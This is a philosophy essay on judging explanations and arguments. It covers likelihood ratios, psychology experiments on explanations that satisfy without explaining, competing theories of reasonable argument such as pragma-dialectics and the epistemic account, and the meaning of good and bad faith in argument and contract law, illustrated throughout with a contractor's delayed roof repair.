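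Defenders of the rule have weakened it in response. Peter Lipton would let people infer the best explanation only if it is good enough, though nobody has a precise test of "good enough". Theo Kuipers would let them conclude only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of the rule. The objection matters less for everyday explanations. A late roof repair usually has one of a few familiar causes, so the client's list is more likely to contain the right one than Leverrier's was.

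The likelihood ratio can also justify some of the virtues. Suppose the client has a weather record with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of rain, and then finds from the timesheets that the crew worked short hours only on wet days. If the timesheets have a ratio of 3, given the weather record, the combined ratio is 12. An explanation with scope in this sense becomes more probable because more of the evidence supports it. Fit with well-established beliefs has a similar defence, since those beliefs already have evidence behind them.

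Simplicity is a less dependable sign that an explanation is reasonable. Suppose a client has a damp ceiling and a blown fuse. A leak over the wiring would explain both, while condensation would explain only the ceiling and a faulty kettle only the fuse. If the leak has a probability of 1 in 100, and the condensation and the kettle fault have independent probabilities of 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, then the two-part explanation starts with a probability of 1 in 50, twice that of the simpler one.

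Some philosophers would give a good explanation more probability than the likelihood ratio allows. Van Fraassen objects that anyone who did this could accept a series of bets that each seemed fair to them but together were certain to lose money. Defenders reply that such a rule might still be worth having if it led people to the truth faster, and some of Igor Douven's work suggests that it does in certain conditions.

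### Satisfaction without substance

These tests are needed because an explanation can satisfy the hearer without being good. Psychologists have looked for cases where people are satisfied by an explanation that explains nothing.

In the most famous study, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people using a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to use the machine first. The experimenter gave no reason, an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

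| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a familiar request without attending to its content, but pay attention when agreeing would take some effort.

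Popular accounts usually leave out the large favours and report that any "because" will do. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), complains that even the careful version has little evidence behind it. The effect of the empty reason on small favours amounts to five more people agreeing, a difference of 33 percentage points with a standard error (a measure of how much chance is likely to affect the figure) of 14. The evidence that empty reasons help more with small favours than with large ones is weaker still, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

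Valerie Folkes reported in 1985 that two further photocopier studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not replicate the result. In another study, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. But Folkes used different wordings, and Langer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that people are sometimes mindless. People may also let a stranger copy five pages out of politeness, without finding the stranger's explanation satisfying.

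In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people directly how satisfying they found good and bad explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble setting aside their own knowledge when they imagine another person's view. The bad one only restated that people are worse at judging what others know than what they know themselves. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which did not fix the flaw in the bad explanation.

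People without training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations as unsatisfying on average, but as slightly satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience. Students taking a neuroscience course were also more satisfied with the neuroscience included. Experts were not, and they rated good explanations lower when it was added. This result has held up better than the photocopier result. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) replicated it and found that adding pictures of brains made no further difference. Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) combined 60 experiments and found a small but reliable effect that varied widely between studies.

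Experiments on simplicity give a more mixed picture. Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked people to diagnose imaginary aliens with two symptoms, which either one disease or a pair of diseases could explain. People tended to prefer the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to choose the pair, even when they knew how common each disease was. But Zemla and colleagues (2023) report in *Not So Simple!* that people preferred fewer causes when explanations left out how the causes worked, and more causes when explanations included it. A contractor might therefore make an account more satisfying by adding a second cause and describing in detail how it worked, even if it had nothing to do with the delay.

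A subjectivist could reply that the added neuroscience made the bad explanations better for the people who liked them. The experiments cannot refute this, because the researchers used their own standard to class some explanations as bad. But it is an odd way to describe the participants' judgments. They presumably liked the neuroscience because they thought it helped to explain the finding, and would have thought less of it if they had learned that it didn't. If so, they were treating their own satisfaction as something that could be mistaken.

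Satisfaction with an explanation is still some evidence that it is correct. Every group in the study by Weisberg and colleagues rated the good explanations above the bad ones. In experiments by Douven and Jonah Schupbach, people who gave more weight to how well a hypothesis explained the evidence also tended to judge probabilities more accurately. But satisfaction may be weak evidence. If correct explanations satisfied a client eight times in ten and incorrect ones six times in ten, the client's satisfaction would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, slightly lower than that of the contractor's word.

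## Standards for a reasonable argument

An argument can convince people without giving them any good reason to believe its conclusion. A client might accept that rain delayed the repair only because the contractor has been arguing the point for an hour and the client wants to go home. Most theorists of argument would deny this client was rational. Godden (2015), in *Argumentation, Rationality, and Psychology of Reasoning*, finds that otherwise competing theories share the idea that rational people base their views on reasons and respond to those reasons in the right way. The theories disagree about what makes a reason good. Some theorists look at how well the premises support the conclusion, while others look at the people the argument addresses or at the rules of the discussion.

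Part of the disagreement is over the word "argument". Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, points out that it can mean a set of premises with a conclusion, the act of putting them forward, or an exchange between people. Euclid's proof that there is no highest prime number is an argument in the first sense, even if nobody has ever disputed it. Here, "argument" has the first sense, and "discussion" means an exchange between people. How well people conduct a discussion doesn't determine whether the arguments in it are good.

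### Support for the conclusion

John Biro and Harvey Siegel have defended an epistemic account since the early 1990s. On their view, an argument is good to the extent that its premises make it rational to believe its conclusion, whatever its effect on the listener. If the gauge readings strongly support the claim that it rained, an argument based on them is good even if the client refuses to look at it. Even if the client and the contractor both believe in dreams, it is a bad argument to say that it must have rained because the contractor dreamt so.

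Alvin Goldman also takes an epistemic approach, but according to Lo Presti (2012), in *Procedural Reasonableness and Normativity of Argumentation*, he ranks true belief above every other value of argumentation. Aiming for true belief differs from aiming for justified belief, because a justified belief can be false.

The epistemic account still allows some variation. Siegel and Biro (2006), in *Rationality, Reasonableness, And Critical Rationalism*, say that how much support is enough depends on the subject, the purpose and the circumstances. Whether the client is justified in believing the conclusion also depends on the client's evidence. If the contractor quotes a gauge that the client has good reason to distrust, the client isn't yet justified, even if the readings strongly support the conclusion. These are the interest-relative and evidence-relative kinds of dependence, and neither makes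 an argument good just because someone accepts it.

The account is therefore a natural choice for anyone who wants an objective standard, but it doesn't prove that there is one. Using it to judge an argument requires a theory of justification. A relativist could agree that good arguments justify their conclusions, and add that what counts as justification depends on one's epistemic system.

Lo Presti raises a different problem for the account with a counterexample in which militants seize every source of information in a community and silence their critics with threats. Because only the militants have the information, only they can draw correct conclusions about how to run the society. Something about the way they argue is plainly unreasonable, but Lo Presti thinks a theory concerned with true and justified belief cannot explain what.

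Biro and Siegel could partly explain why the militants are unreasonable. The militants have shown the public no evidence, so they have not justified anyone else's belief, and by silencing critics they make it harder to discover their own mistakes. But suppose a contractor shows the client every record, makes an overwhelming case, and then threatens to leave the roof open if the client asks one more question. The contractor's conduct is unreasonable even though the argument is good. A theorist therefore needs a standard for conduct as well as one for arguments. Siegel accepts that people can legitimately judge arguments and discussions in several ways, though he gives epistemic standards priority.

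### The people the argument addresses

In *The New Rhetoric* (1958), the philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca judged arguments by the audiences they are meant for. Ohler (2003) explains in *Rationality in Argumentation* that Perelman used "rational" for what people can demonstrate from self-evident truths, as in mathematics, whatever their upbringing or period. He used "reasonable" for what people can argue is probable or acceptable, which depends on the history and circumstances of the audience as the speaker imagines it. For example, a contractor arguing that a twelve-day delay is forgivable has no axioms to work from and must start from what the client already believes about promises and weather.

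A speaker can win over a prejudiced audience by appealing to its prejudices. Perelman's answer to this problem is the universal audience, an imagined audience of all reasonable people. A speaker who wants to convince people, not just persuade one group, should offer arguments that the universal audience would accept.

But the speaker imagines this audience, and a bigoted speaker may picture an audience of reasonable people who are all bigots. If we object that reasonable people would see how weak the speaker's reasons are, we are using the quality of the reasons to decide who belongs in the audience, so the audience no longer explains what makes the reasons good. The rhetoric scholar David Zarefsky has made a related complaint, that Perelman never says which features an argument needs to deserve the universal audience's assent.

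Christopher Tindale, who has developed Perelman's approach, would begin with the actual audience and ask what its members would accept if they could see beyond their own perspective. This is useful advice for a speaker, and it would stop the contractor from relying on the client's dislike of weather forecasters. But following it still requires a way to tell a prejudice from a good reason, and the audience's own opinion cannot provide one.

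Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, two of the founders of informal logic (the study of arguments in ordinary language), give the audience a smaller role. They hold that a good argument must have acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises. "It rained on the second of May" may be acceptable to the client and relevant to a twelve-day delay, but it isn't sufficient to explain the delay. "Roofers work hard" may be acceptable without being relevant. Acceptability, like justification, is different from truth.

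If acceptable meant only "accepted by the listener", the test would have the same trouble with prejudice. In a 1987 article, Johnson and Blair appeal instead to a community of model participants, who are knowledgeable, reflective, open and alert to possible objections. They mean real people, the best available judges of the subject, who might be experienced surveyors if the question is about roofs. This is much better than asking one credulous client, but the best available judges can share a mistake, and we choose them for how well they handle evidence.

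Relevance and sufficiency depend even less on the audience. Blair later wrote that what makes premises support a conclusion is a question for epistemology, and Siegel comments that it would be hard to find a clearer statement of the epistemic view. So Blair, one of the test's two authors, agrees with the epistemic account, at least about support.

Johnson added a requirement in *Manifest Rationality* (2000). Besides premises and a conclusion, an argument should have a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer responds to objections and rival positions. For example, a contractor who blames the rain should say why the crew didn't use sheeting. Johnson wants arguers to respond even to criticisms they know are misguided, because an argument should be both rational and seen to be rational.

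Ohler objects that Johnson's definition of rationality doesn't support this requirement. Johnson defines rationality as using, giving and acting on reasons, which implies at most that more reasons are better and doesn't tell the contractor which objections to answer. Ohler suggests borrowing Perelman's idea that the audience's situation and common knowledge determine this. The suggestion is plausible, and it gives the audience a role that no subjectivist can exploit, because what listeners are likely to be wondering affects only which objections need an answer, not whether the answer is good.

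### Rules for a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics, a theory that provides rules for judging moves in a discussion. They start from the idea that people argue to resolve differences of opinion. Their model of how to do this well is a four-stage "critical discussion".

In the confrontation stage, the contractor claims that rain delayed the repair and the client expresses doubt. In the opening stage, they settle who has to defend which claim and what they both accept, such as the figures from a particular weather station. In the argumentation stage, the contractor defends the claim and the client criticises the defence. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence has succeeded. Real discussions are rarely this tidy, so theorists use the model to analyse and judge them and do not expect anyone to follow it exactly.

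Ten rules govern the discussion. This table paraphrases the simplified version in van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels's *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* (2009).

| Rule | What it asks of the discussants |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Let each other put forward claims and doubts |
| Obligation to defend | Defend your claim when someone asks you to |
| Standpoint | Attack only what the other side has actually claimed |
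| Relevance | Defend a claim with arguments that bear on it |
| Unexpressed premise | Own up to the premises you left unstated, and don't invent any for the other side |
| Starting point | Don't misreport what both sides have accepted |
| Validity | Don't present invalid reasoning as conclusive |
| Argument scheme | When reasoning is not meant to be conclusive, use a suitable kind of argument, such as an analogy, and use it correctly |
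| Concluding | Drop a claim if its defence fails, and drop your doubt if the defence succeeds |
| Language use | Speak clearly, and don't twist the other side's words |

In this theory, a fallacy is a move that breaks one of these rules.

The rules themselves have to pass two tests. A rule has "problem validity" if it helps people resolve disagreements on their merits. The freedom rule passes the first test because two people cannot resolve a disagreement if one of them is not allowed to state it. A rule has "conventional validity" if the people in the discussion accept it. Neither is validity in the logical sense. Breaking the rules makes agreement harder to reach, though following them doesn't guarantee it.

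The theory lets the discussants choose their starting points. If both accept the airport's weather figures, they may argue from those figures even if the airport is forty kilometres away. But their agreement can't make an invalid argument valid, and whether a rule helps to resolve disagreements depends on how discussions work. The theory also requires conventional validity, however, so there was reason to find out what ordinary people think of the rules.

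### Testing the rules on ordinary people

Van Eemeren and his colleagues spent more than a decade on such experiments. In a typical one, participants read 48 short invented dialogues and rated how reasonable the last reply was, from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The reply broke a rule in 36 of the dialogues and none in the other 12.

*The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002), an earlier report on the Dutch experiments, gives examples of personal attacks. One person says that Fords drive better, and the other replies that the speaker doesn't know the first thing about cars. This direct attack breaks the freedom rule by trying to disqualify the speaker. An indirect attack questions the speaker's motives, for instance by pointing out that the company they recommend belongs to their father-in-law. A "you too" reply accuses the speaker of the same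 fault. Some personal attacks are sound, however. When a scientist says that their research has always been honest, it is fair to reply that they have twice been caught tampering with the results.

The researchers repeated the study of personal attacks in four other countries, adapting the dialogues to each (a Dutch remark about meatballs became a Spanish one about chorizo in lentils). The participants were 15 to 19 years old. The table shows the mean ratings.

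| Country | People | Direct attack | Indirect attack | "You too" | All three attacks | Sound reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 92 | 2.91 | 3.90 | 4.45 | 3.75 | 5.29 |
| England | 60 | 3.32 | 4.13 | 4.54 | 3.99 | 5.24 |
| Germany | 41 | 2.99 | 3.52 | 3.93 | 3.48 | 4.88 |
| Spain | 47 | 3.51 | 4.23 | 4.49 | 4.08 | 4.93 |
| Indonesia | 50 | 3.21 | 3.75 | 4.53 | 3.83 | 5.10 |

In every country, participants rated the sound replies as more reasonable than the rule-breaking attacks and ranked the three kinds of attack in the same order. But they didn't always rate the attacks as unreasonable. The "you too" replies scored above the scale's midpoint of 4 everywhere except Germany, and in this Spanish study their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the sound replies.

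Participants may also have been reacting to rudeness. To guard against this, the researchers made many of the sound replies rude as well, with phrases like "Are you out of your mind?" They also set the dialogues in homes, politics and science. Science and politics are both formal, so if only manners mattered, people should have judged attacks in the two settings alike, but Dutch participants were harsher about attacks in science (3.22) than in politics (3.94) or at home (4.09). This evidence is weaker outside the Netherlands, since the setting made no significant difference in England, Germany and Indonesia, and Spanish participants were most lenient about politics.

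The Dutch experiments covered many other fallacies, some of which need not be rude. Threats of violence scored 2.04, against 5.64 for comparable sound replies. Appeals to popular opinion scored 2.77 against 5.88, and slippery-slope arguments 3.31 against 5.31. Bank employees ranked the personal attacks in the same order as the pupils. The researchers tested four of the ten rules, mostly on Dutch secondary-school pupils, using examples they had designed to be clear. This is good evidence that such people recognise clear violations of those four rules. Evidence from other countries covers only personal attacks.

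It is less clear that people have the rules in mind. When 24 Dutch participants explained their ratings in writing, the researchers could interpret only 170 of the 288 answers. People's opinions on the topic also affected their judgement. In a study of 85 pupils, the more they agreed with a claim, the less reasonable they found an attack on the person making it (an average correlation of −0.42). In one dialogue, a politician said that larger primary-school classes do no harm, and a critic replied that the politician had to say so because their party was planning education cuts. Pupils who disagreed with the politician rated this reply 5.15 on average, and those who agreed rated it 3.50. Across the whole study, though, pupils rated the fallacies (3.96) below the sound replies (4.82).

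The most revealing failure concerns reductio ad absurdum, a legitimate form of argument that refutes a claim by showing that something false follows from it. Its fallacious imitation rejects a claim because something merely unwelcome follows from it. Participants hardly distinguished the two, rating reductio 4.39 and the imitation 3.92. The researchers say that participants failed to recognise the imitation as a false move, which makes sense only if a move can be fallacious whatever most people think of it. If popular acceptance decided what was reasonable, reductio itself would be only just reasonable, a conclusion the researchers don't draw.

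### Agreeing for a bad reason

Siegel and Biro's main objection to pragma-dialectics is that people can follow the rules together and still end up with a belief they have no good reason to hold. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. On the pragma-dialectical account, if two people resolve a disagreement by following reasonable rules, the belief they reach is reasonable.
2. Two people can do this and reach a belief for which neither has any good reason.
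3. Such a belief is not reasonable.
4. Therefore, the pragma-dialectical account is mistaken.

Their example for the second step is a discussion between two white racists about whether to vote for a black candidate. One plans to, because the candidate reminds them of their father. The other points out that they both have a low opinion of black people's abilities, and the first changes their mind. Neither has silenced the other, dodged a question or misreported what they both accept. They have resolved their disagreement, but their prejudices do not justify the conclusion.

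Bart Garssen and Jan van Laar replied for pragma-dialectics in 2010. According to Lo Presti, they think argumentation theorists shouldn't rule on people's starting points. If two voters agree to settle their dispute by deciding which candidate is more handsome, theorists shouldn't declare in advance that this is wrong. They add that the participants can always reopen the question, and that agreement alone cannot make a form of reasoning appropriate, because the reasoning must also promote critical testing.

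Siegel and Biro took this as an admission that the procedure does not ensure a justified belief, and they seem to be right. Being able to reopen the question helps only if somebody raises the right objection, and perhaps nobody will in a town where everyone shares the prejudice.

Lo Presti rejects the first step. He says that pragma-dialecticians use "reasonable" to describe how people reach a conclusion, not the conclusion itself, and that Siegel and Biro therefore beg the question when they fault the theory for not meeting their own definition. This reply protects the theory from the argument. But the two voters presumably wanted to know whether the candidate deserved their votes, not just to stop disagreeing. A theory that doesn't address whether they should believe their conclusion cannot be a full account of reasonable argument.

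Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer a more ambitious defence, which attacks the notion of a good reason that the third step relies on. They argue that any attempt to justify a claim must continue forever, go in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. They take this problem, known as the Münchhausen trilemma, from the critical rationalists, followers of Karl Popper who hold that people can test and criticise claims but never positively support them. Popper wrote that "there are no such things as good positive reasons".

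Siegel and Biro reply that the trilemma is a problem for certainty, which they don't demand. A chain of reasons can stop, without being arbitrary, at a claim that nobody has good reason to doubt. The client may believe that it rained because the gauge says so. If someone then reports that the gauge leaks, the client can compare it with another one and stop there unless a new doubt arises. Siegel and Biro admit that this doesn't solve the old problem of how justification is ultimately structured, but it is enough to explain how the client's belief could be better supported than the racists'. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also need a difference of this kind, since they offer reasons for accepting their own theory.

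### One standard or several

McKeon (2024), in *A Case for Different Standards of Argumentative Rationality*, suggests that the two sides use different standards, and that both standards are legitimate. He restates the racists' reasoning as an argument: nobody of a certain race should hold public office, the candidate is of that race, and so the candidate should not hold public office. The argument is valid and both racists accept its premises, so it meets the pragma-dialectical standard, but it fails the epistemic standard because its first premise is unjustifiable. In McKeon's view, using either standard to refute the other begs the question.

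His case for having more than one standard is simple:

1. The premises of an argument can make it rational to believe the conclusion in different ways.
2. There is no good reason to pick out one of these ways as the only genuine one.
3. Therefore, argument has more than one standard of rationality.

The standard that applies to an argument depends on what the arguer is trying to do. Someone who aims at knowledge must meet the epistemic standard, while someone who aims at rational persuasion must argue from what the other person accepts. This makes the choice of standard interest-relative, but it does little to support subjectivism, because arguers can be wrong about whether they have met the standard. A contractor, for example, can sincerely but mistakenly believe that their argument follows from what the client has accepted.

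The second premise is the doubtful one, because the aims are hard to separate. A client who wants to be persuaded about the rain usually wants to be persuaded only if it did rain. Pragma-dialecticians' own claim that their rules help people resolve disagreements "on the merits" is also a reason to side with Siegel and give epistemic standards priority. If a claim has merit whenever it survives the objections that the two arguers happen to raise, then the racists' conclusion has merit. If it must survive the objections that they ought to raise, somebody has to decide which objections are good, and that looks like a question about evidence. McKeon doubts that anyone can show one standard to have priority without first assuming a particular view of what a good argument is. But pragma-dialecticians can hardly object to that assumption here, because they seem to rely on it when they talk about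 merits.

McKeon ends up less sure that there are several standards. He now leans towards a single, less demanding one, on which a belief is rational if you have reasons for it, good or bad. This usefully separates people who reason badly from people who don't reason at all. But a contractor whose reason for believing it rained is a dream may then count as rational, and a client who wants to criticise that belief still has to say why a dream is a worse reason than a rain gauge reading.

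## Good faith in the person arguing

If the contractor blames the delay on rain without believing it, that is dishonest, but rain may still have caused the delay. People often respond to an argument by accusing the other side of bad faith, as if that showed a flaw in the argument. Whether it does depends partly on what good faith is, and people use the phrase for at least four things.

One kind of good faith is sincerity, or believing what you say. Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024) write in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing* that van Eemeren and Grootendorst require speakers to believe that their premises and conclusion are acceptable and that the premises justify the conclusion. Another kind is honesty about aims. A contractor who claims to want to find the cause of a delay, but is really stalling until it is too late for the client to sue, is dishonest about aims even if everything they say about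 the weather is true.

Good faith can also mean cooperation. The philosopher H. P. Grice held that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its shared purpose requires. Usually that means giving enough information, saying only what they have evidence for, keeping to the point and speaking clearly. Some people also count willingness to be corrected as part of good faith, because there seems little point in giving reasons to someone who will ignore them.

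Jean-Paul Sartre used "bad faith" for something else, a kind of self-deception in which people hide their own freedom from themselves.

### Four awkward cases

The four candidates give different results for a devil's advocate, a defence lawyer, a self-deceived partisan, and a troll who posts a sound proof to annoy people.

| | Believes the conclusion | Honest about aims | Cooperative | Willing to be corrected |
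|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Not necessarily | Yes, if they announce the role | Yes | Usually |
| Defence lawyer | Not necessarily | Yes | Only as far as a trial requires | Not in court |
| Self-deceived partisan | Yes | As far as they know | Tries to be | No, but thinks so |
| Troll with a sound proof | Yes | No | No | No |

*Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) describes a devil's advocate as a cooperative arguer who plays the opponent for the sake of the argument. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, Callard recalls arguing against the practice as a student in 1993. She told her class that conversation depends on trust, and that only people who are open about what they think can learn from others or teach them. The class banned devil's advocacy for the rest of the year.

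Her argument works best against people who keep the role secret. If a surveyor tells the client, "Let me put the contractor's side for a moment," the client isn't misled about what the surveyor believes. But people can abuse the label. Terzian and Corbalán (2024), in *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force*, note that devil's advocacy has a bad reputation outside universities. Someone who really holds an ugly opinion can call themselves a devil's advocate to air it without having to answer for it.

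The contractor's defence lawyer may privately suspect that rain had little to do with the delay. Arguing that it did deceives nobody, because everyone in court knows that the lawyer's job is to present one side, though producing a forged weather record would be deceptive. The lawyer also does not intend to change sides, however strong the opposing evidence becomes, since the judge is the person in a trial who needs an open mind.

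An example of a partisan is the contractor's brother, who sincerely blames the rain and finds some reason to dismiss every record that suggests otherwise. No evidence is likely to change his mind, but he isn't lying. Unlike a liar, he may not realize what he is doing, so a friend might help him by pointing it out.

The troll's proof is about the Monty Hall problem. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens a losing door that the contestant didn't pick, and then offers the chance to swap. The first pick is right one time in three, and then swapping loses. The other two times, the host has to open the only other losing door, so swapping wins. The contestant should therefore swap. Many people find this answer infuriating, so the troll posts the proof on a forum while pretending to be a confused beginner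 who wants help. The troll believes the whole proof but is lying about why they posted it.

These cases favour a narrow definition, on which people argue in good faith when they are honest about their beliefs and aims. They don't have to believe everything they argue for, as long as they don't mislead anyone about what they believe. Requiring belief in every premise would rule out reductio ad absurdum, which starts from a claim the arguer rejects. Willingness to be corrected is a separate virtue, and people can be honest about lacking it. A client who falsely claims to be open to persuasion is arguing in bad faith, but one who says "nothing will change my mind" is not, though they may be wasting the contractor's time.

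*“Bad faith” means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* gives a similar definition and supports it with the example of negotiation. Nobody expects a negotiator's main aim to be discovering the truth, so negotiating in good faith can't require that aim. It must instead be a limit on how people pursue the aims they do have.

### Honesty and fair dealing in law

Legal definitions of good faith differ on whether honesty is enough. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law on sales and other business dealings that American states have adopted with variations. Until 2001, its general definition of good faith was "honesty in fact in the conduct or transaction concerned". Lawyers call this a subjective test because it depends on the party's state of mind. The current definition adds "the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". This second test is objective, because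 people can sincerely believe they are dealing fairly and still fail it.

Suppose a contract lets a tile supplier choose any delivery date in May. The supplier picks the last day just to squeeze an extra fee out of the contractor, openly says so, and considers it normal business. The supplier has been honest but may well fail the test of fair dealing. The *Official Comments to Article 1*, published by ALI and NCCUSL, the two bodies responsible for the code, explain that fair dealing concerns how fairly people act, not how carefully. Sending the wrong tiles by mistake is therefore not bad faith in itself.

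General contract law combines the two tests in a similar way. Eisenberg says in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (2018) that a party must at least have believed their conduct was proper, but that this belief isn't enough. The contractor's self-deceived brother would pass a test of honesty but might fail one of fair dealing. People who accuse someone like him of bad faith may have something like the second test in mind.

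The legal scholar Robert Summers argued in 1968 that "good faith" is an "excluder", a phrase with no general meaning of its own that only rules out various kinds of bad faith. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who made a similar point about the word "real". Calling something a real duck may mean that it isn't a decoy, or that it isn't a toy, depending on what someone might have suspected. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, adopted Summers's view in its official comments.

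In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a customer agrees to pay whatever they judge to be reasonable for some services, then refuses to make any judgement once the work is done. This refusal is bad faith, and a court will set the price.

Critics object that defining good faith as the absence of bad faith begs the question and gives people too little guidance. Summers (2009) replies in *Good Faith Revisited* that courts give specific reasons for calling something bad faith, and that these reasons can guide later cases. Anyone who prefers a positive rule can also derive one from the negative rule. In the example, the positive rule would require the customer to use reasonable judgement in setting the price. Even so, Feinman (2014) suggests that defining good faith negatively may have added to lawyers' lasting unease about the doctrine.

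Summers's reply shows how an excluder can guide people, but not what the excluded kinds of conduct have in common. In argument, most of them seem to involve misleading someone about beliefs or aims. The range is wider in contracts, where the customer who refuses to name a price may not have deceived anybody.

Summers answers the charge that good faith is merely subjective by arguing that courts rarely conflict over what counts as good or bad faith and that outcomes are often predictable. This is good evidence that judges aren't just following their personal feelings, but weaker evidence that their standard would hold whatever anyone thought of it, because judges with similar training might also agree about a convention. The *Restatement* refers to "community standards of decency, fairness or reasonableness", so the test of good faith, like the test of the reasonable person, may be objective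 only in the lawyers' weaker sense.

### Does bad faith make an argument worse?

Dalla Rosa and Mancini think that insincere arguing is still arguing, just as a promise made with no intention of keeping it is still a promise. On their account, people who argue take responsibility for believing their premises and conclusion, whether or not they believe them. The client can therefore hold the contractor to an insincere argument and examine it like any other.

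The troll's motives for posting the proof don't affect whether it is sound. An argument's validity and the truth of its premises don't depend on why someone offers it, unless the premises are about that person's motives.

Rejecting an argument just because of who offers it, or why, is an ad hominem error, from the Latin for "to the person". *Virtue and Argument* (Bowell and Kingsbury, 2013) gives the example of the head of a brewing company who argues against raising the legal drinking age. The brewer stands to gain if people accept the conclusion. That is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but the brewer's reasons may still be sound.

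A speaker's reliability does matter when listeners have to take a premise on trust. In the earlier example, the contractor's word that rain caused the delay had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the client learns that this contractor blames rain for every late job, whatever the real cause, the ratio falls to 1 and the contractor's word is no longer evidence. Honest speakers can also be unreliable. Bowell and Kingsbury point out that people have reason to doubt distances reported by a witness with poor depth perception.

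Listeners sometimes have to take the reasoning on trust as well. Bowell and Kingsbury imagine someone who follows the Monty Hall proof while an expert explains it, but can't reconstruct it ten minutes later. This person may reasonably go on believing that contestants should swap, because reliable experts say the proof is watertight. A troll's assurance would be a much poorer reason. But the proof is equally good whoever vouches for it, and someone who can follow it doesn't need anyone's assurance.

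### Evidence somebody has selected

True premises can mislead if the speaker has left something out. In another of Bowell and Kingsbury's examples, someone argues that Tom probably isn't fluent in German, because he is a New Zealander and only 2 per cent of New Zealanders are. The argument seems strong until you learn that Tom is New Zealand's ambassador to Germany, and a speaker who knew this and didn't mention it has misled you.

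Bowell and Kingsbury suggest two ways of understanding the case. The stated premises may strongly support the conclusion for anyone who knows nothing else about Tom, in which case the speaker's character does not affect that support. Or the argument may have an unstated premise, that nothing unusual about Tom makes him likely to speak German. The speaker's character then matters because the listener relies on the speaker for that premise.

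The likelihood ratio shows how much difference selection can make. Suppose there are ten site reports, and a report is favourable to the contractor if it says that rain stopped work. Each report has a probability of 0.8 of being favourable if rain was the main cause of the delay, and 0.4 if it was not. Suppose also that, on either possibility, the reports are independent of each other. The client draws three at random, and all three are favourable:

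LR = (0.8 / 0.4)³ = 8

A client who began at 0.5 should now be about 89 per cent confident that rain was the main cause.

Now suppose that an advocate for the contractor reads all ten reports first, and would show the client three favourable ones whenever there are at least three to show. The client again sees three favourable reports, but has learned only that at least three of the ten were favourable. This was almost certain if rain was the cause, and quite likely even if it wasn't:

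LR = P(at least 3 of 10 favourable given rain) / P(at least 3 of 10 favourable given no rain) ≈ 0.9999 / 0.833 ≈ 1.2

Here "given rain" means that rain was the main cause, and "given no rain" means that it was not. The same client should move only from 0.5 to about 0.55.

The client should therefore ask for the other seven reports, because the advocate's three would look the same whether or not the others were favourable. If all seven are unfavourable, each has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 / 0.6, or one third, and the ten reports together favour the other explanation by about 270 to 1. If five of the seven are favourable, making eight in all, the ten together favour rain by about 28 to 1.

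An advocate who openly says "I picked the best three" is being honest, but the ratio is still about 1.2. It would be the same if the contractor's brother had picked the reports that way without noticing. How someone chose the evidence matters, and their motives matter only as a clue to that.

This helps answer whether bad faith makes an argument worse. The premise "three reports drawn at random were favourable" supports the conclusion much more than "the advocate found three favourable reports among ten". A dishonest advocate presents the second as if it were the first. A client who suspects this has good reason to be less convinced, and isn't committing an ad hominem error. If the advocate hands over all ten reports, the client has much less to worry about, whatever the advocate's motives.

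### Should people assume bad faith?

Some people think it is naive to presume good faith at all. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People argue in bad faith whenever their real reasons differ from the ones they give.
2. Two people who only want the right answer will usually agree soon after sharing what they know.
3. Most disagreements that people care about last much longer than that.
4. Therefore, most disagreements that people care about involve bad faith.

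To see the appeal of the second step, suppose the client remembers the tiles arriving on a Tuesday, but the contractor checks the delivery note and says it was a Wednesday. The client will probably accept this at once. But the two of them may argue for months over whether rain delayed the repair. The sceptic's explanation is that they care much more about money than rain, and are arguing about rain because the contract makes the payment depend on it.

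The sceptics recommend answering what people say on its merits, even when they argue in bad faith, since on their view shunning everyone who does so would leave hardly anybody to talk to. If that fails, it is better to name the motive you suspect than to make a general accusation. A contractor can respond to "you're blaming the rain because that's the only delay you get paid for" much more easily than to "you're arguing in bad faith".

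This advice is sensible, but two steps in the argument for it are weak. *"Bad faith" means intentionally misrepresenting your beliefs* rejects the definition in the first step because bias isn't deliberate. The contractor's brother gives the reasons he thinks he has. The second step is doubtful because a delivery note is unusually decisive evidence. When the evidence is complicated or people start from different probabilities, they may disagree honestly for a long time.

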